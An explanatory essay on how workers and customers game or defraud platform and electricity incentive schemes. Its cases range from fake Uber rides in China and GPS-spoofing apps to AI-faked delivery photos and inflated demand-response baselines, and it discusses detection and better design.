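Platforms can vary pay by place instead, so that everyone in the same area gets the same terms. Selcuk and Gokpinar model a ride-hailing city in *Incentivizing flexible workers in the gig economy*. They find that letting the driver's share of the fare differ between areas leads to more rides, higher profits and greater benefits for passengers than a single share, because it draws drivers to unpopular areas without raising fares there. They cite Lyft's Bonus Zones, which pay extra for pick-ups in certain areas, as an example. They also mention that Bolt, another ride-hailing company, has tested lower commissions for its top-rated drivers, which makes pay depend on the person again.

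## False trips, false locations and false traffic reports

Platforms also pay for events that never happened, such as trips without a passenger. These differ from refusing a $3 order or hoarding a scooter indoors, which are things people actually do. Drivers are most tempted to invent trips when the platform pays a lump sum for reaching a target.

### What the last trip is worth

Uber's *Driver Promotions* gives the example of an extra $100 for completing 30 trips in three days. The bonus averages $3.33 a trip, but a driver who stops at 29 gets none of it, so the 30th trip earns its fare plus $100. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Quests Are Changing* warns drivers not to fall one trip short and says promotions can make up 40% of a driver's income on a platform.

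Before the deadline, one more trip is worth the bonus times the increase in the driver's chance of reaching the target. Suppose a driver has a 10% chance of getting no trips in the last hour, 30% of getting one, 40% of getting two and 20% of getting three. The table shows how much of the $100 bonus an invented trip would then be worth.

| Trips still needed | Chance of the bonus with real trips only | Chance with one invented trip | Value of the invented trip |
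|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | $10 |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | $30 |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | $40 |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | $20 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | $0 |

Near the end of the hour, when no more real trips are possible, a driver who is one trip short gains the full $100 by inventing one.

A driver can invent a trip cheaply by secretly booking their own ride, because they pay the fare as the passenger and get most of it back as the driver. If the fare is $10 and the platform keeps 25%, each invented trip costs the driver $2.50. A driver who is three trips short of a $100 bonus for 30 trips can collect it by spending $7.50. Inventing all 30 trips would cost $75, which is still less than the bonus.

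The lump sum also makes cheating harder to deter. Suppose a driver who gets caught loses $1,000 of future work. If Uber paid $3.33 on every trip instead of a lump sum, a driver would gain 83 cents from an invented trip, and a 1-in-1,200 chance of getting caught would cancel that out. With the lump sum, a driver at 29 trips gains $97.50 from inventing one more, so the chance would have to be almost 1 in 10.

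Platforms use threshold bonuses because they can buy extra work cheaply. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an algorithm at the Chinese delivery company Meituan plans them. A bonus for a target that a courier would reach anyway buys no extra work, and couriers ignore a target that is far out of reach. The algorithm therefore sets the target just above a courier's usual volume, which it estimates from the recent deliveries of couriers with similar records. As a result, many couriers will finish slightly short of the target, where an invented delivery is worth the most. Invented deliveries could then raise the next target for honest couriers in the same group, much as Soviet planners raised a factory's target after a good year.

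Drivers can also game a trip target with real passengers by choosing short rides, since a five-minute trip counts as much as an hour-long one. Uber removed this advantage when it replaced trip targets with earnings targets. *Quest Goals* (Giles, 2024) presents the change as a way to keep drivers' earnings "top of mind". Inventing trips now costs more but is still profitable. At a 25% commission, a driver who is $30 short of the target has to book $40 of false fares and loses $10 to the commission.

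### Fake rides on Uber in China

In 2015 Uber was spending heavily in China to catch up with Didi Kuaidi, which had about 78% of the ride-hailing market to Uber's 11%. Uber gave passengers free rides and paid drivers bonuses of up to three times the fare, according to a Bloomberg report in the Macau Daily Times, *One driver explains how he’s helping rip off Uber* (2015). Because Uber paid the fare on free rides, faking a trip cost little.

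China Daily's *Phantom rides leave Uber drivers in a quandary* (2015) describes a new driver, Wang Xiangyu, who received a booking from someone offering to pretend to take a ride. Wang would receive 50 yuan (about $8), the value of Uber's coupon for new passengers, and give the booker 25 yuan as commission. He accepted and carried a real Didi passenger during the fake trip, so both companies paid a bonus for the same drive. Professional bookers made a living this way, and traders sold them accounts online.

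Another driver, whom Bloomberg called James Li, invented passengers for journeys he was making anyway, such as the drive to a real pick-up at the airport. He earned 8,000 yuan from Uber in a month, on top of his 3,000-yuan salary as a security guard.

Li's car did go to the airport, but the trip was fraud because the passenger did not exist. If a friend had ridden along only to complete a trip target, it would have been gaming, since the trip would have taken place as recorded. Platforms may ban both, but they cannot detect this kind of gaming by looking for false data.

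Nobody knows how common the fake rides were. Uber told Quartz that fraudulent drivers were a "tiny fraction" of the total (*Fake drivers and passengers are boosting Uber's growth in China*). It told Bloomberg that fraud made up less than 10% of bookings, and in July it told China Daily about 3%. Several media reports that month put the figure at 30% to 40%. At about a million bookings a day, the estimates ranged from 30,000 to 400,000 fake rides a day.

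Uber's 3% came from its own detection system, which could count only the fake trips it recognized. If the true share was 30%, the system was missing nine in ten. Uber also had a reason to prefer a low estimate, because it was reporting its trip numbers to shareholders. But China Daily gives no method for the higher figures, and Bloomberg, which interviewed drivers and equipment sellers, found no reliable estimate.

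The cost is uncertain too. Uber had cut its bonus from 50 yuan a trip to 30, and China Daily calculated that it could still be losing more than 2.7 million yuan a day. At a 3% fraud rate, bonuses for fraudulent trips would come to only 900,000 yuan a day. The newspaper does not explain the difference, though free fares may account for some of it.

Honest drivers also lost money. One driver, Liu Quanfeng, received 31 bookings in a week but picked up only 11 passengers, and blamed fake orders for the rest. According to China Daily, drivers lost Uber's subsidies if more than 55% of their bookings were cancelled. Liu's rate was about 65%, so a rule meant to reward reliable drivers could penalize him for other people's fraud.

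Didi told Bloomberg that it had "almost no false bookings", partly because its incentives were lower. But ANZ Bluenotes reports that a Beijing court sentenced two men to eight months and a year in prison for creating fake Didi rides.

### False locations in Indonesia

In Indonesia, motorcycle drivers for Go-Jek (now Gojek) earned one point for a ride, two for a food delivery and three for a parcel, and received a bonus when they had enough points. As the company cut its rates per kilometre, drivers came to depend more on these bonuses. In *‘Ghost Accounts,’ ‘Joki Accounts’ and ‘Account Therapy’*, Mustika and Savirani report from fieldwork in Yogyakarta that some drivers used unofficial apps to falsify their location. A driver could stay at home while the platform recorded them as working. Drivers call these apps *tuyul*, after a child-like spirit that steals for its master.

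Fake orders sometimes reached drivers they weren't meant for. South China Morning Post's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?* describes a Go-Jek driver, Ignasius Yoesrandewanto, who received a request to deliver a locomotive. He cancelled it, but this counted against him because drivers had to complete at least 60% of their bookings in a day to get the top bonus of 200,000 rupiah (about $14).

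The newspaper cites a survey by an Indonesian research institute in which 61% of drivers said they knew somebody who had cheated. This does not give the share of drivers who cheat, because many drivers may know the same cheat. More than 80% received fake orders every week, which is better evidence of how many drivers the cheating affected. Go-Jek's rival Grab said up to 20% of rides in Southeast Asia were fake. It also said it had reduced fraud by 80% in a year, but a company's count of its own fraud has the same weakness here as in China.

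Police in Jakarta arrested 12 people who had allegedly cost Grab 600 million rupiah (about $44,700) in three months. A police official told The Jakarta Post (2018) that the drivers "looked like they were serving passengers while in fact they weren't". In Central Java, police accused eight drivers of using 53 fake accounts to make at least 6 billion rupiah.

Mustika and Savirani see such practices as a way for drivers to survive and as everyday resistance to a company that sets their pay and ranks them by undisclosed rules. Gojek regarded the practices as breaches of contract and told The Jakarta Post (2019) that it would prosecute. Some unofficial software met a need without faking anything. Pixel Envy's *Gojek Drivers Use Third-Party ‘Tuyul’ Apps to Improve Their Working Conditions* quotes the researcher Rida Qadri's finding that Gojek copied one such feature, automatic order acceptance,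 into its official app.

False locations remain a problem in China. Sixth Tone's *Fare Play* (2025) reports that drivers there used illicit software to jump airport queues without being at the airport, or to add 30 to 80 yuan to a fare. Shanghai police took action against 60 suspects. In a case in Liaoning province, authorities shut 220,000 ride-hailing accounts.

### Phones in trees near Chicago

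A platform that needs a driver quickly may use phone locations to choose the nearest one, who can probably start work soonest. In 2020, drivers near Chicago appeared to be exploiting this. The Star's *Amazon drivers are hanging smartphones in trees to get more work* (2020), another Bloomberg report, describes phones hanging in trees outside Amazon delivery stations and branches of Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain. Drivers linked their own phones to the ones in the trees and waited nearby.

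Amazon delivery drivers hung phones by shop doors so that the dispatch system would treat them as the closest drivers, according to Fortune (2020). Bloomberg said that Amazon could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, so a phone by the door could get an offer before a driver parked a block away. According to a passage quoted in *Hanging In Trees* (Birchler, 2020), a moment's lead could decide who got a $15 route.

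A photograph taken in Evanston, Illinois, shows the phones, and people familiar with the scheme explained their purpose. It is less certain whether the phones worked, and no public dispatch records show whether they did. Oddity Central reports that Amazon called the story inaccurate and the tactic ineffective, while a driver said that the company knew about it and did nothing.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the rule relied on small differences in distance that hardly mattered. A driver a block away could reach the door perhaps a minute later, which few customers would notice, but because the system always chose the nearest phone, that minute would cost the driver the whole $15. The system could have treated everyone within a few minutes' walk as equally near and offered the job to whoever had waited longest. Drivers already in the car park would then have gained nothing by hanging a phone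 in a tree, although someone at home could still have done so to join the queue.

The practice is on the border between gaming and fraud. The phone in the tree reported its true location and the driver did deliver the order, but the driver was somewhere else when the phone reported that location. Other drivers lost work, while customers probably got their groceries about as quickly as they would have otherwise.

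### False reports to navigation apps

Navigation apps influence traffic only through advice. When drivers take a suggested shortcut, the people who live along it get the extra cars. Residents cannot earn money from the app, but they can try to make their street quieter by falsely reporting that it is blocked.

Roadworks led Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, to send drivers past the house of a resident of Takoma Park, near Washington, D.C., named Connor. Every rush hour for two weeks, he falsely reported a crash, a speed trap or some other obstruction, until the app removed him, according to a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald reprinted in 2016. Schneier on Security's *Waze Data Poisoning* describes other residents coordinating their reports to make them more credible.

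Waze said that such efforts could not work for long, because it can tell whether the person reporting is moving, and other drivers soon correct a false report. This correction depends on some drivers continuing to use the street, so a false report can last longest where there is little traffic. If 60 Waze users an hour normally pass and a false crash report diverts 90% of them, one still comes through every ten minutes on average, which is enough to show that the road is clear. On a lane with six users an hour, the same diversion would leave an average gap of 100 minutes.

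Connor's two weeks of reports show that he got past the app's checks for a time, but the published accounts include no traffic counts showing that fewer cars came. The evidence from Los Angeles is even weaker. A resident there told TheBlaze (2014) that several people had said they would file false reports, but that probably none would admit to it. Her own four-mile commute could still take two hours.

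The Berlin artist Simon Weckert created a false traffic jam without filing any reports. He pulled a handcart of 99 phones, all running Google Maps, through the city at walking pace, and the map showed heavy traffic. The jam existed only on Google Maps, according to the Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020). Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* reports that Weckert had the idea after the app mistook a crowd at a May Day demonstration for traffic.

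The phones sent accurate data, since all 99 were moving slowly along the street. The mistake was to treat each phone as a car. According to Android Authority, Weckert said the trick needed an otherwise empty street and that one vehicle passing at normal speed would end it.

Weckert's video is good evidence that the map changed, but not that traffic did. Digital Trends says that Google Maps sent drivers to other streets but gives no measurements. Any effect on traffic was probably small, because the street was empty. Drivers farther away may have avoided it, but if many cars had been using it, their speeds would have cleared the jam from the map.

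### How the checks fail

Platforms can check a driver's phone for false-location software. Mustika and Savirani describe a contest in which new versions of the unofficial apps appear as Gojek learns to detect the old ones. The check may also catch drivers who make every trip they claim and use unofficial software only for convenience, such as to accept orders automatically. Gojek first told drivers to uninstall the software. Drivers who had not done so after seven days lost their bonuses, and those who still had not after another 21 days lost their accounts. The delay gives drivers time to correct a mistake, but it also lets cheats keep collecting bonuses for another week.

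Operators can also test whether a recorded journey is physically possible. *A Location Validation Technique to Mitigate GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2024) divides the distance between two position reports by the farthest a vehicle could have travelled in that time. A result above 1 triggers an alarm. If a car can travel at most 300 metres in ten seconds but its reported position moves 900 metres, the result is 3. The test misses false journeys at ordinary speeds, and it may flag an honest driver whose phone briefly gives a wrong position among tall buildings. The paper's experiments used 380 simulated trips in Singapore, so they give little evidence of how often real phones would cause false alarms.

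Comparing several sources of location data makes a false position harder to maintain. The method in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) checks satellite positions against wireless signals and the phone's motion sensors, without extra hardware. But closer checks require more data about where people go. *Quantifying the Tradeoff Between Cybersecurity and Location Privacy* (2021) examines this conflict by adding noise to location records, which protects privacy but can also hide a false trip.

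Even an accurate check flags many honest people when fraud is rare. Suppose a platform handles a million trips a day, and its check detects 90% of the fake ones but also flags 2% of the honest ones. The table compares the 3% fraud rate Uber reported in China with its target of 0.5%.

| Fake share of trips | Fake trips flagged | Honest trips flagged | Honest share of flagged trips |
|---|---|---|---|
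| 3% | 27,000 | 19,400 | 42% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 82% |

As the platform reduces fraud, its check still flags about as many honest trips as before, so these come to make up most of the flagged trips. An automatic penalty that was defensible when fraud was common can then fall mainly on people who did nothing wrong.

Few records of false fraud alarms are available because platforms rarely publish them. Seow and Zhang (2021) report a case from China in which a glitch recorded a courier as late and the system immediately fined him half of his earnings. The system was checking punctuality rather than fraud, but workers can lose pay to a false alarm in either kind of check before anyone looks at the evidence.

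Identity checks only verify who the driver is, so a driver who passes one can still invent a trip. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber introduced face matching to combat driver fraud, especially in China. DoorDash requires a selfie that matches an official document, but ABC News' *DoorDash steps up driver ID checks after traffic safety complaints* describes how authorized drivers let others use their accounts, sometimes for money. CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* (2026) found drivers in California still working on rented or stolen accounts.

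### Photographs as proof of delivery

Platforms can ask a second person to confirm that a trip or delivery took place, but this fails if that person is an accomplice, as the people who booked false trips in China were. For deliveries, Uber lets merchants require a signature, a photo of the recipient's identity document or a picture of the delivered order. The first two need someone to be at home. A picture can also be used for food left on a doorstep, but it comes from the courier, who is paid for the delivery and so has a financial interest in showing that it took place.

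Image generators have made delivery photos easy to fake. In late December 2025, Byrne Hobart of Austin, Texas, said a DoorDash driver had accepted his order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an AI-generated image of food at his front door. Another Austin customer reported the same experience with a driver who had the same display name. ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026) says DoorDash appeared to have confirmed the story. The Daily Dot reports that readers disagreed about whether the app accepts stored images or only live photos. Requiring live photos would help only if the driver had not altered the app or the phone.

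A similar claim from late 2026 has less support. Ghosh (2026), in *Did Relle get his TV?*, reports that a customer accused UPS of using an AI-generated photo to mark a television as delivered. The claim rests on the customer's own video.

Customers can also use AI-generated images to deny that they received what they ordered. A Dubai café said a customer had sent an AI-generated photo to get a refund (Husain, 2026, *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*). A Los Angeles pizzeria successfully fought a DoorDash refund claim based on a fake picture (Goldstein, 2026, *How An L.A. Deep-dish Pizzeria Beat An AI Photo Scam*).

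These are individual cases, so they don't show how often couriers or customers fake photos. But faked photos make disputes harder to settle fairly. If the platform trusts the courier's photo, a customer may pay for food that never came. If it trusts the customer's, an honest courier or restaurant may lose the money for an order that arrived in good condition.

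## Electricity: payments for using less than a predicted amount

In demand response, many electricity suppliers and grid operators ask customers to use less for an hour or more when power is scarce, and pay them for each unit saved. A meter records how much each customer used, but the supplier or operator can only estimate the baseline, which is how much the customer would otherwise have used.

### From meter readings to money

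A common formula for the baseline takes the customer's average use in the same hours of the last ten ordinary days, leaving out weekends, holidays and earlier events. Many schemes then correct it for conditions on the day by adding

use shortly before the event − average use at that time on the ten days.

Without this adjustment, a household with electric heating could cut its use on a very cold day and still seem to have saved nothing.

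Suppose a household pays 25p per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and usually uses 2 kWh between 5 and 6 p.m. For an event in that hour, its supplier sets the baseline at 2 kWh and offers £3 for every kWh below it. If the household uses 1.2 kWh, it earns £2.40.

Suppose the household leaves an empty oven on during one of the ten baseline days and uses an extra 1 kWh. This costs 25p but raises the average by 0.1 kWh, which adds 30p to the reward for each event while that day still counts, so the household profits after a single event.

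The adjustment is easier to exploit. If it depends on the hour before the event, wasting 1 kWh in that hour raises the baseline by 1 kWh for each hour of the event. The household spends 25p and earns an extra £3 for a one-hour event, or £6 for a two-hour one. The adjustment also overpays honest customers. Someone who runs the dishwasher at 4 p.m. instead of during a one-hour event at 5 p.m. lowers their use during the event by 1 kWh and raises their baseline by 1 kWh, so they receive £6 for moving 1 kWh.

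Households need advance notice to exploit the adjustment. If the supplier announces the event only after 4 p.m., a household would have to waste power at that hour every day to be ready. Its usual use at that hour would then rise too, and the adjustment would be zero. But late notice also gives customers less time to plan a real cut.

Another option is to cap the adjustment, as New York's grid operator proposed. According to a later order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale power markets, FERC accepted the operator's baseline method in 2013 but told it to justify the cap. With a 20% cap, the household in the example could add at most 0.4 kWh to its baseline. That would still earn it £1.20 for 10p of wasted power. A cap therefore limits the loss without removing the incentive, and it also underpays honest customers on unusually cold days.

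### When inflating the baseline pays

Let *c* be the cost of using one more kWh, minus whatever that use is worth to the customer. Let *r* be the reward per kWh, *N* the number of days in the average, and *k* the number of events that take place while the inflated day still counts. Wasting 1 kWh on an ordinary day pays when

*k* × *r* / *N* > *c*.

Customers rarely know *k* in advance. If each day has the same chance *q* of an event, then on average *N* × *q* / (1 − *q*) events will take place before newer ordinary days push the inflated one out of the average. Substituting this for *k* gives

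*q* / (1 − *q*) > *c* / *r*.

Averaging over more days does not discourage a patient customer from wasting electricity to raise the baseline. With 20 days instead of ten, a wasted kWh adds half as much to each baseline but counts for twice as many events, so the number of days cancels out.

Uncertainty about the hour has a larger effect. If a one-hour event could fall in any of four evening hours, the household has to waste 1 kWh in each of them, which quadruples the cost. The table shows how likely an event must be on a given day for inflating the baseline to be profitable, at a retail price of 25p per kWh.

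| Reward per kWh | Household knows the hour | Event could fall in any of four hours |
|---|---|---|
| £3 | 8% | 25% |
| £1 | 20% | 50% |
| 31p | 45% | 76% |

These figures assume that the extra power is worthless to the household. But a household with a home battery can charge it during the baseline hours and use the power later. If the battery loses a tenth of the energy, an extra kWh on the meter costs only 2.5p. At a reward of £3, inflating the baseline then makes money if the chance of an event is above 0.8%. A factory with its own generator can also inflate its baseline, by running the generator less and buying more from the grid.

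### Two paper mills in Maine

In 2007 two paper mills did this under a rule that also let them control how often they were paid. New England's grid operator allowed large customers to offer each day to cut their use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on the next working day. A customer's first baseline was its average use of grid power over five working days. After that, the operator updated the average with newer readings but left out every day on which it had accepted an offer.

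The lowest offer allowed was $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and the market price was almost always higher. A customer who offered at $50 every day would therefore have nearly every offer accepted, and its baseline would hardly change. This puts *q* close to 1 in the formula above, so one day of inflated electricity use would keep earning the customer money almost indefinitely.

Rumford Paper's mill used about 95 megawatts (MW) day and night and normally generated nearly all of it on site. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how Richard Silkman of Competitive Energy Services, a consulting firm, proposed turning the generator down while the grid operator measured the mill's baseline. Rumford cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 MW for five days in July. It expected to spend $120,000 on replacement power and to recover this within a week. Rumford then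 ran the generator as before, and the grid operator counted this normal operation as a reduction in the mill's use of grid electricity.

Over about six months, the operator paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened. Rumford received $2.84 million, the consultants received $166,841, and the company that had enrolled the mill received the rest. Rumford's managers had repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultants had assured them it was.

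Lincoln Paper and Tissue did the same on a smaller scale, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). On each of the five baseline days, it reduced its generator's output by 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m. and restored it just after 6 p.m. The replacement power cost about $10,000, and Lincoln later received $379,016. However, its baseline fell from 19.39 to 17.73 MW because a few of its offers missed the deadline or failed to clear.

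The mills did turn down their generators and buy more power, which alone would be gaming in the sense used here. But they also offered every day to make cuts they did not intend to make. FERC treated those offers as false statements and the whole scheme as fraud.

A rule change ended the payments before any penalties were imposed. In February 2008 the grid operator tied the minimum offer to fuel prices, which raised it from $50 to $121 per MWh over a weekend. The operator then accepted offers less often, so baselines again followed customers' actual use. Rumford stopped making offers, and the operator accepted none from Lincoln after 7 February.

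The penalties took much longer and came to far less than FERC had first announced or its staff had sought:

| Party | Penalty first sought or imposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | $10 million, plus $2.84 million to repay | $3.04 million in total (2013), because of bankruptcy |
| Lincoln Paper | $5 million, plus $379,016 to repay | Claims for the full amounts in bankruptcy (2016), with actual payment uncertain |
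| Competitive Energy Services | $7.5 million, plus $166,841 to repay | $708,159, plus $166,841 (2020) |
| Richard Silkman | $1.25 million | $600,000 (2020) |

FERC's 2013 penalty order against the firm and its order against Silkman list the amounts sought from the consultants, and FERC's list of enforcement cases includes the final settlement. Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud.

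Bankruptcy greatly weakened the deterrent. If a mill expected to return its $2.84 million and pay another $10 million, a 22% chance of getting caught would make the scheme unprofitable. Rumford in effect paid a penalty of only $200,000. If a mill expected to return the money and pay only that penalty, the chance would have to be above 93%.

### The lights at Camden Yards

On 24 September 2010, people in Baltimore noticed that the lights were on at the Camden Yards baseball stadium, although the Orioles were not playing there that day. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had just declared an emergency that would start two hours later. The stadium's owner, the Maryland Stadium Authority, had agreed to use less power during such emergencies.

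The stadium's contract was with Enerwise, a company that enrolled customers and shared their payments. Enerwise mostly calculated savings by a "same day" method, which compared a customer's use during an event with its use in the hours around it. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them in May 2009 to "turn on everything" they could before an event. Before a test that August, they switched on the lights and ventilation, then shut them down 15 minutes before it began. In 2010 they increased their electricity use before three real emergencies, which, as with station flipping, added to a shortage just before they were supposed to relieve it.

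The lights brought in no money, however. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers in the area would together have exceeded their commitment even without the lights. In 2010, PJM noticed the extra load before settling the payments and rejected the same-day method. Measured by another method, the stadium had still cut its use by the 4.3 MW it had promised.

Enerwise had registered the stadium for a reduction that required two backup generators to run at once, although it knew that this could make them shut down. For the test, it sent an engineer to bypass a safety sensor. Enerwise made $20,726 from this capacity, which the stadium could not reliably provide. Without admitting or denying a violation, it agreed to repay that sum with interest, pay a $780,000 penalty and spend $500,000 on better meters and automatic controls.

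### Choosing which days count

A company can also raise its baseline, without wasting power, by choosing when to offer reductions. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, give the example of a factory that uses 100 MWh an hour on Mondays and Tuesdays and 60 on the other weekdays. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline reflects only its use on Mondays and Tuesdays. The factory then gets credit for saving 40 MWh an hour while following its normal timetable.

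PJM's formula made this slightly easier because it averaged a customer's use on the four highest-use days of the last five ordinary weekdays. If use on the five days was 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 MWh, the baseline was 10.5 MWh, although the five-day average was 10 MWh.

Chen and Kleit studied 71 participants around Philadelphia from January 2010 to August 2011 to find out whether companies exploited such differences. They looked at offers made on cool days after hot ones. Electricity prices are usually lower on cool days, so a company that responds to prices should prefer to offer during the hot spell. But if it waits until the hot days count toward its baseline, its normal use on a cool day will look like a large saving. Participants could ask PJM to correct their baselines for temperature but seldom did.

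Baselines were systematically higher than participants' estimated use, especially for experienced participants, and the suspicious pattern of offers became more common over time. This is good evidence that companies were paid for savings they did not make, but weaker evidence that they intended this, because the researchers could not see the companies' offer prices or their use in hours without an accepted offer. Companies whose use happened to fall on cool days may also have stayed in the scheme longer because it suited them.

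Until April 2012, PJM subtracted part of the retail price from its payments. FERC's Order 745 ended this deduction by requiring grid operators to pay the full wholesale price, which increased the incentive to inflate baselines. If the wholesale price was $100 per MWh and the deduction had been $60, the payment rose from $40 to $100. Inflating a baseline therefore became worthwhile even when an event was less likely. An appeals court struck the order down in 2014, but the Supreme Court upheld FERC's authority in January 2016.

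### Larger cases, and new tests

Later cases have involved much larger sums. In January 2024 the industrial gas company Linde agreed to repay $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty over its participation in a demand response program run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. Its electricity supplier agreed to repay another $7.7 million.

Voltus, which enrols customers much as Enerwise did, settled allegations in January 2025 that it had registered some customers without their knowledge and collected money for reductions those customers would not have made if called on. According to FERC, the company agreed to repay $7.1 million and pay a $10.9 million penalty. A better baseline formula would not have prevented this, because the alleged fraud was in the registration rather than in gaming by customers.

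In November 2025, FERC approved stricter tests for demand response in MISO's region, according to Troutman Energy Report. The changes make it harder for customers to avoid tests that require them to reduce their use, and tighten the tests for customers who promise to reduce their use to a fixed level. Such tests can expose customers who do not exist or cannot respond. They are less effective against customers who raise their use beforehand, as the Camden Yards stadium did before its own test.

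The largest penalty so far came in April 2026, when FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay $722 million and return about $410 million. They had been paid for a project that was supposed to make customers more energy-efficient, but FERC found that the project did not reduce energy use. The company disputed this finding and parts of FERC's authority over it, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026). The case raised the same question of what customers would have used without the payment, although it did not involve a daily baseline.

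### What households do

A household can earn money from demand response without inflating its baseline or making any effort. Suppose its use between 5 and 6 p.m. is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5 kWh, depending on who is home. Its baseline will be about 2 kWh. In half of all events, it will seem to have saved 0.5 kWh and will earn £1.50. If the supplier charges nothing when use is above the baseline, the household earns an average of 75p per event without changing its behaviour. If it can choose which events to join, it can do better by joining only when everyone will be out.

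A randomized trial can separate real cuts from these windfalls and from deliberate inflation of baselines. If households receive the rebate offer at random, the households without it show what the others would have used. If the households with the offer use less during events, the difference is a real cut. If they use more than the others in the same hours of ordinary days, they are probably inflating their baselines. Wolak (2006), in *Residential customer response to real-time pricing*, used this design for a rebate experiment with households in Anaheim, California.

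A much larger test of the first kind began in Britain in November 2022, when the grid operator, now called NESO, launched the Demand Flexibility Service to pay homes and businesses for using less at peak times. In the first winter, 1.6 million of them saved 3,300 MWh over 22 events, according to the Centre for Sustainable Energy's *Household engagement with the Demand Flexibility Service 2022/23* (2023). This is about 2 kWh each for the whole winter, or £6 at £3 per kWh.

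There were 22 events in five months, so the chance of one on any given day was about 15%. At that rate, according to the table above, a household earning £3 per kWh could have profited from inflating its baseline if it knew the hour of the event, but not if it had to cover four possible hours. Either way, it would have had to waste power day after day for a small return.

To evaluate the service in the winter of 2023/24, Bernard, Metcalfe and Schein (2026) randomly assigned 2.6 million customers to be encouraged to sign up and 119,999 to a control group. Many of those encouraged did not join, so the researchers had to work out the effect on those who did. For example, if encouragement raises sign-ups by 10 percentage points and lowers the whole group's use by 2%, the additional participants must have cut theirs by about 20%.

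Across 16 events, customers who joined because of the encouragement reduced their peak use by 23.1%. This is strong evidence that the payments changed what people did, because a household that had only inflated its baseline would have used as much during events as the control group. But the figure does not show how much of the money paid for real cuts, or whether some participants also used more on ordinary days.

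On this evidence, ordinary households make real reductions. Some are also paid for reductions they would have made anyway, since any drop below the baseline earns a payment. Deliberately inflating the baseline is probably less common, because it takes planning and earns little, but these results do not measure it.

Customers had less reason to inflate their baselines as the payments fell. NESO's *Nearly 2 million households and businesses registered for Demand Flexibility Service* reports that the service cost £1.2 million in the winter of 2024/25 and saved 3,917.7 MWh over 44 uses, an average of 31p per kWh. At this rate, wasting 1 kWh on one of ten baseline days adds only 3p to the payment for each later event, so it would take nine events to recover the 25p cost of the electricity. Wasting 1 kWh in the adjustment window would earn a profit of only 6p. The service now runs all year and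 competes with other ways of balancing the grid, which should help to keep its price down.

Baselines can also be too low. Todd, Cappers and colleagues report in *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods* that even the best methods in common use remain biased, and that one cause is spillover from event days to ordinary days. A family that starts running the dishwasher at night on event days may end up doing so every day. After ten ordinary days, its baseline has fallen by the full amount, so the family earns nothing for the change even though it helps the grid all year.

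### Baselines that customers cannot raise

A supplier can remove the incentive to waste electricity by setting the baseline from other people's use. If it measures savings against a control group, a wasted kWh costs the household 25p and earns nothing. This works for large groups but not for single households, whose use varies too much. If one household's use in a given hour typically varies by 1 kWh, the average for 10,000 independent households varies by only 0.01 kWh. The grid operator can therefore pay a supplier accurately for its customers' combined savings, but the supplier still has to divide the money among them. For a fair comparison, the supplier also has to choose the control group at random from people who want to join, and then refuse to pay them. The method doesn't suit a paper mill, because there is no large group of nearly identical mills to compare it with.

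Large customers could instead declare their own baselines and pay a penalty when they are wrong on ordinary days. With a 10% chance of an event and a reward of £3 per kWh, overstating the baseline by 1 kWh earns 30p a day on average. The penalty applies on only nine days in ten, so it must be above 33p per kWh to outweigh this gain. This rule could suit a mill with steady use, if the mill cannot switch its generator on and off to match the declaration.

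This method would work poorly for the household above. Whether the household declares 2 kWh or 2.5 kWh, it will be wrong by 0.5 kWh on average and pay about 17p in penalties on each ordinary day. It therefore has an incentive to declare the higher figure. These numbers come from the example, not a trial.

The FTC's *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2010) suggests thinking of demand response as giving customers rights to power. If the rights are free, everyone wants a larger baseline. If customers have to buy them in advance at the price they will get for selling them back, they gain nothing by overstating the baseline. At £3 per kWh, for example, overstating it by 1 kWh costs £3 and earns £3.

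Britain now sometimes has more wind and solar power than it can use, so suppliers can also pay customers to use more electricity. In three randomized trials in 2024 and 2025, OVO Energy paid customers to use more during some events and less during others. NESO reports that about 107,000 customers took part. If both payments depend on the same baseline, inflating it raises the reward for using less but lowers the reward for using more. The two effects cancel out only if both kinds of event are equally common, pay the same and fall in the same hours.

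Time-varying prices need no baseline. In the example, using 1 kWh during an event costs the household 25p plus the £3 reward it gives up. A price of £3.25 per kWh during events would give it the same reason to cut back, but it would earn nothing by wasting power on ordinary days. A household that was out would avoid the high price but receive no reward.

Households use less electricity at peak times when the price is higher then. *Household Response to Dynamic Pricing of Electricity* reviews 17 experiments and finds that prices which follow a fixed daily schedule reduce peak use by 3% to 6%. Critical-peak prices, which rise sharply on a few days at short notice, reduce it by 13% to 20%. In a Texas field experiment, Burkhardt, Gillingham and Kopalle (2019) found that critical-peak pricing reduced use by 14%, with about three-quarters of the reduction coming from air conditioning. Bushnell,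 Hobbs and Wolak (2009), in *When It Comes to Demand Response, Is FERC Its Own Worst Enemy?*, warn that relying too much on baselines nobody can verify may crowd out customers' response to prices.

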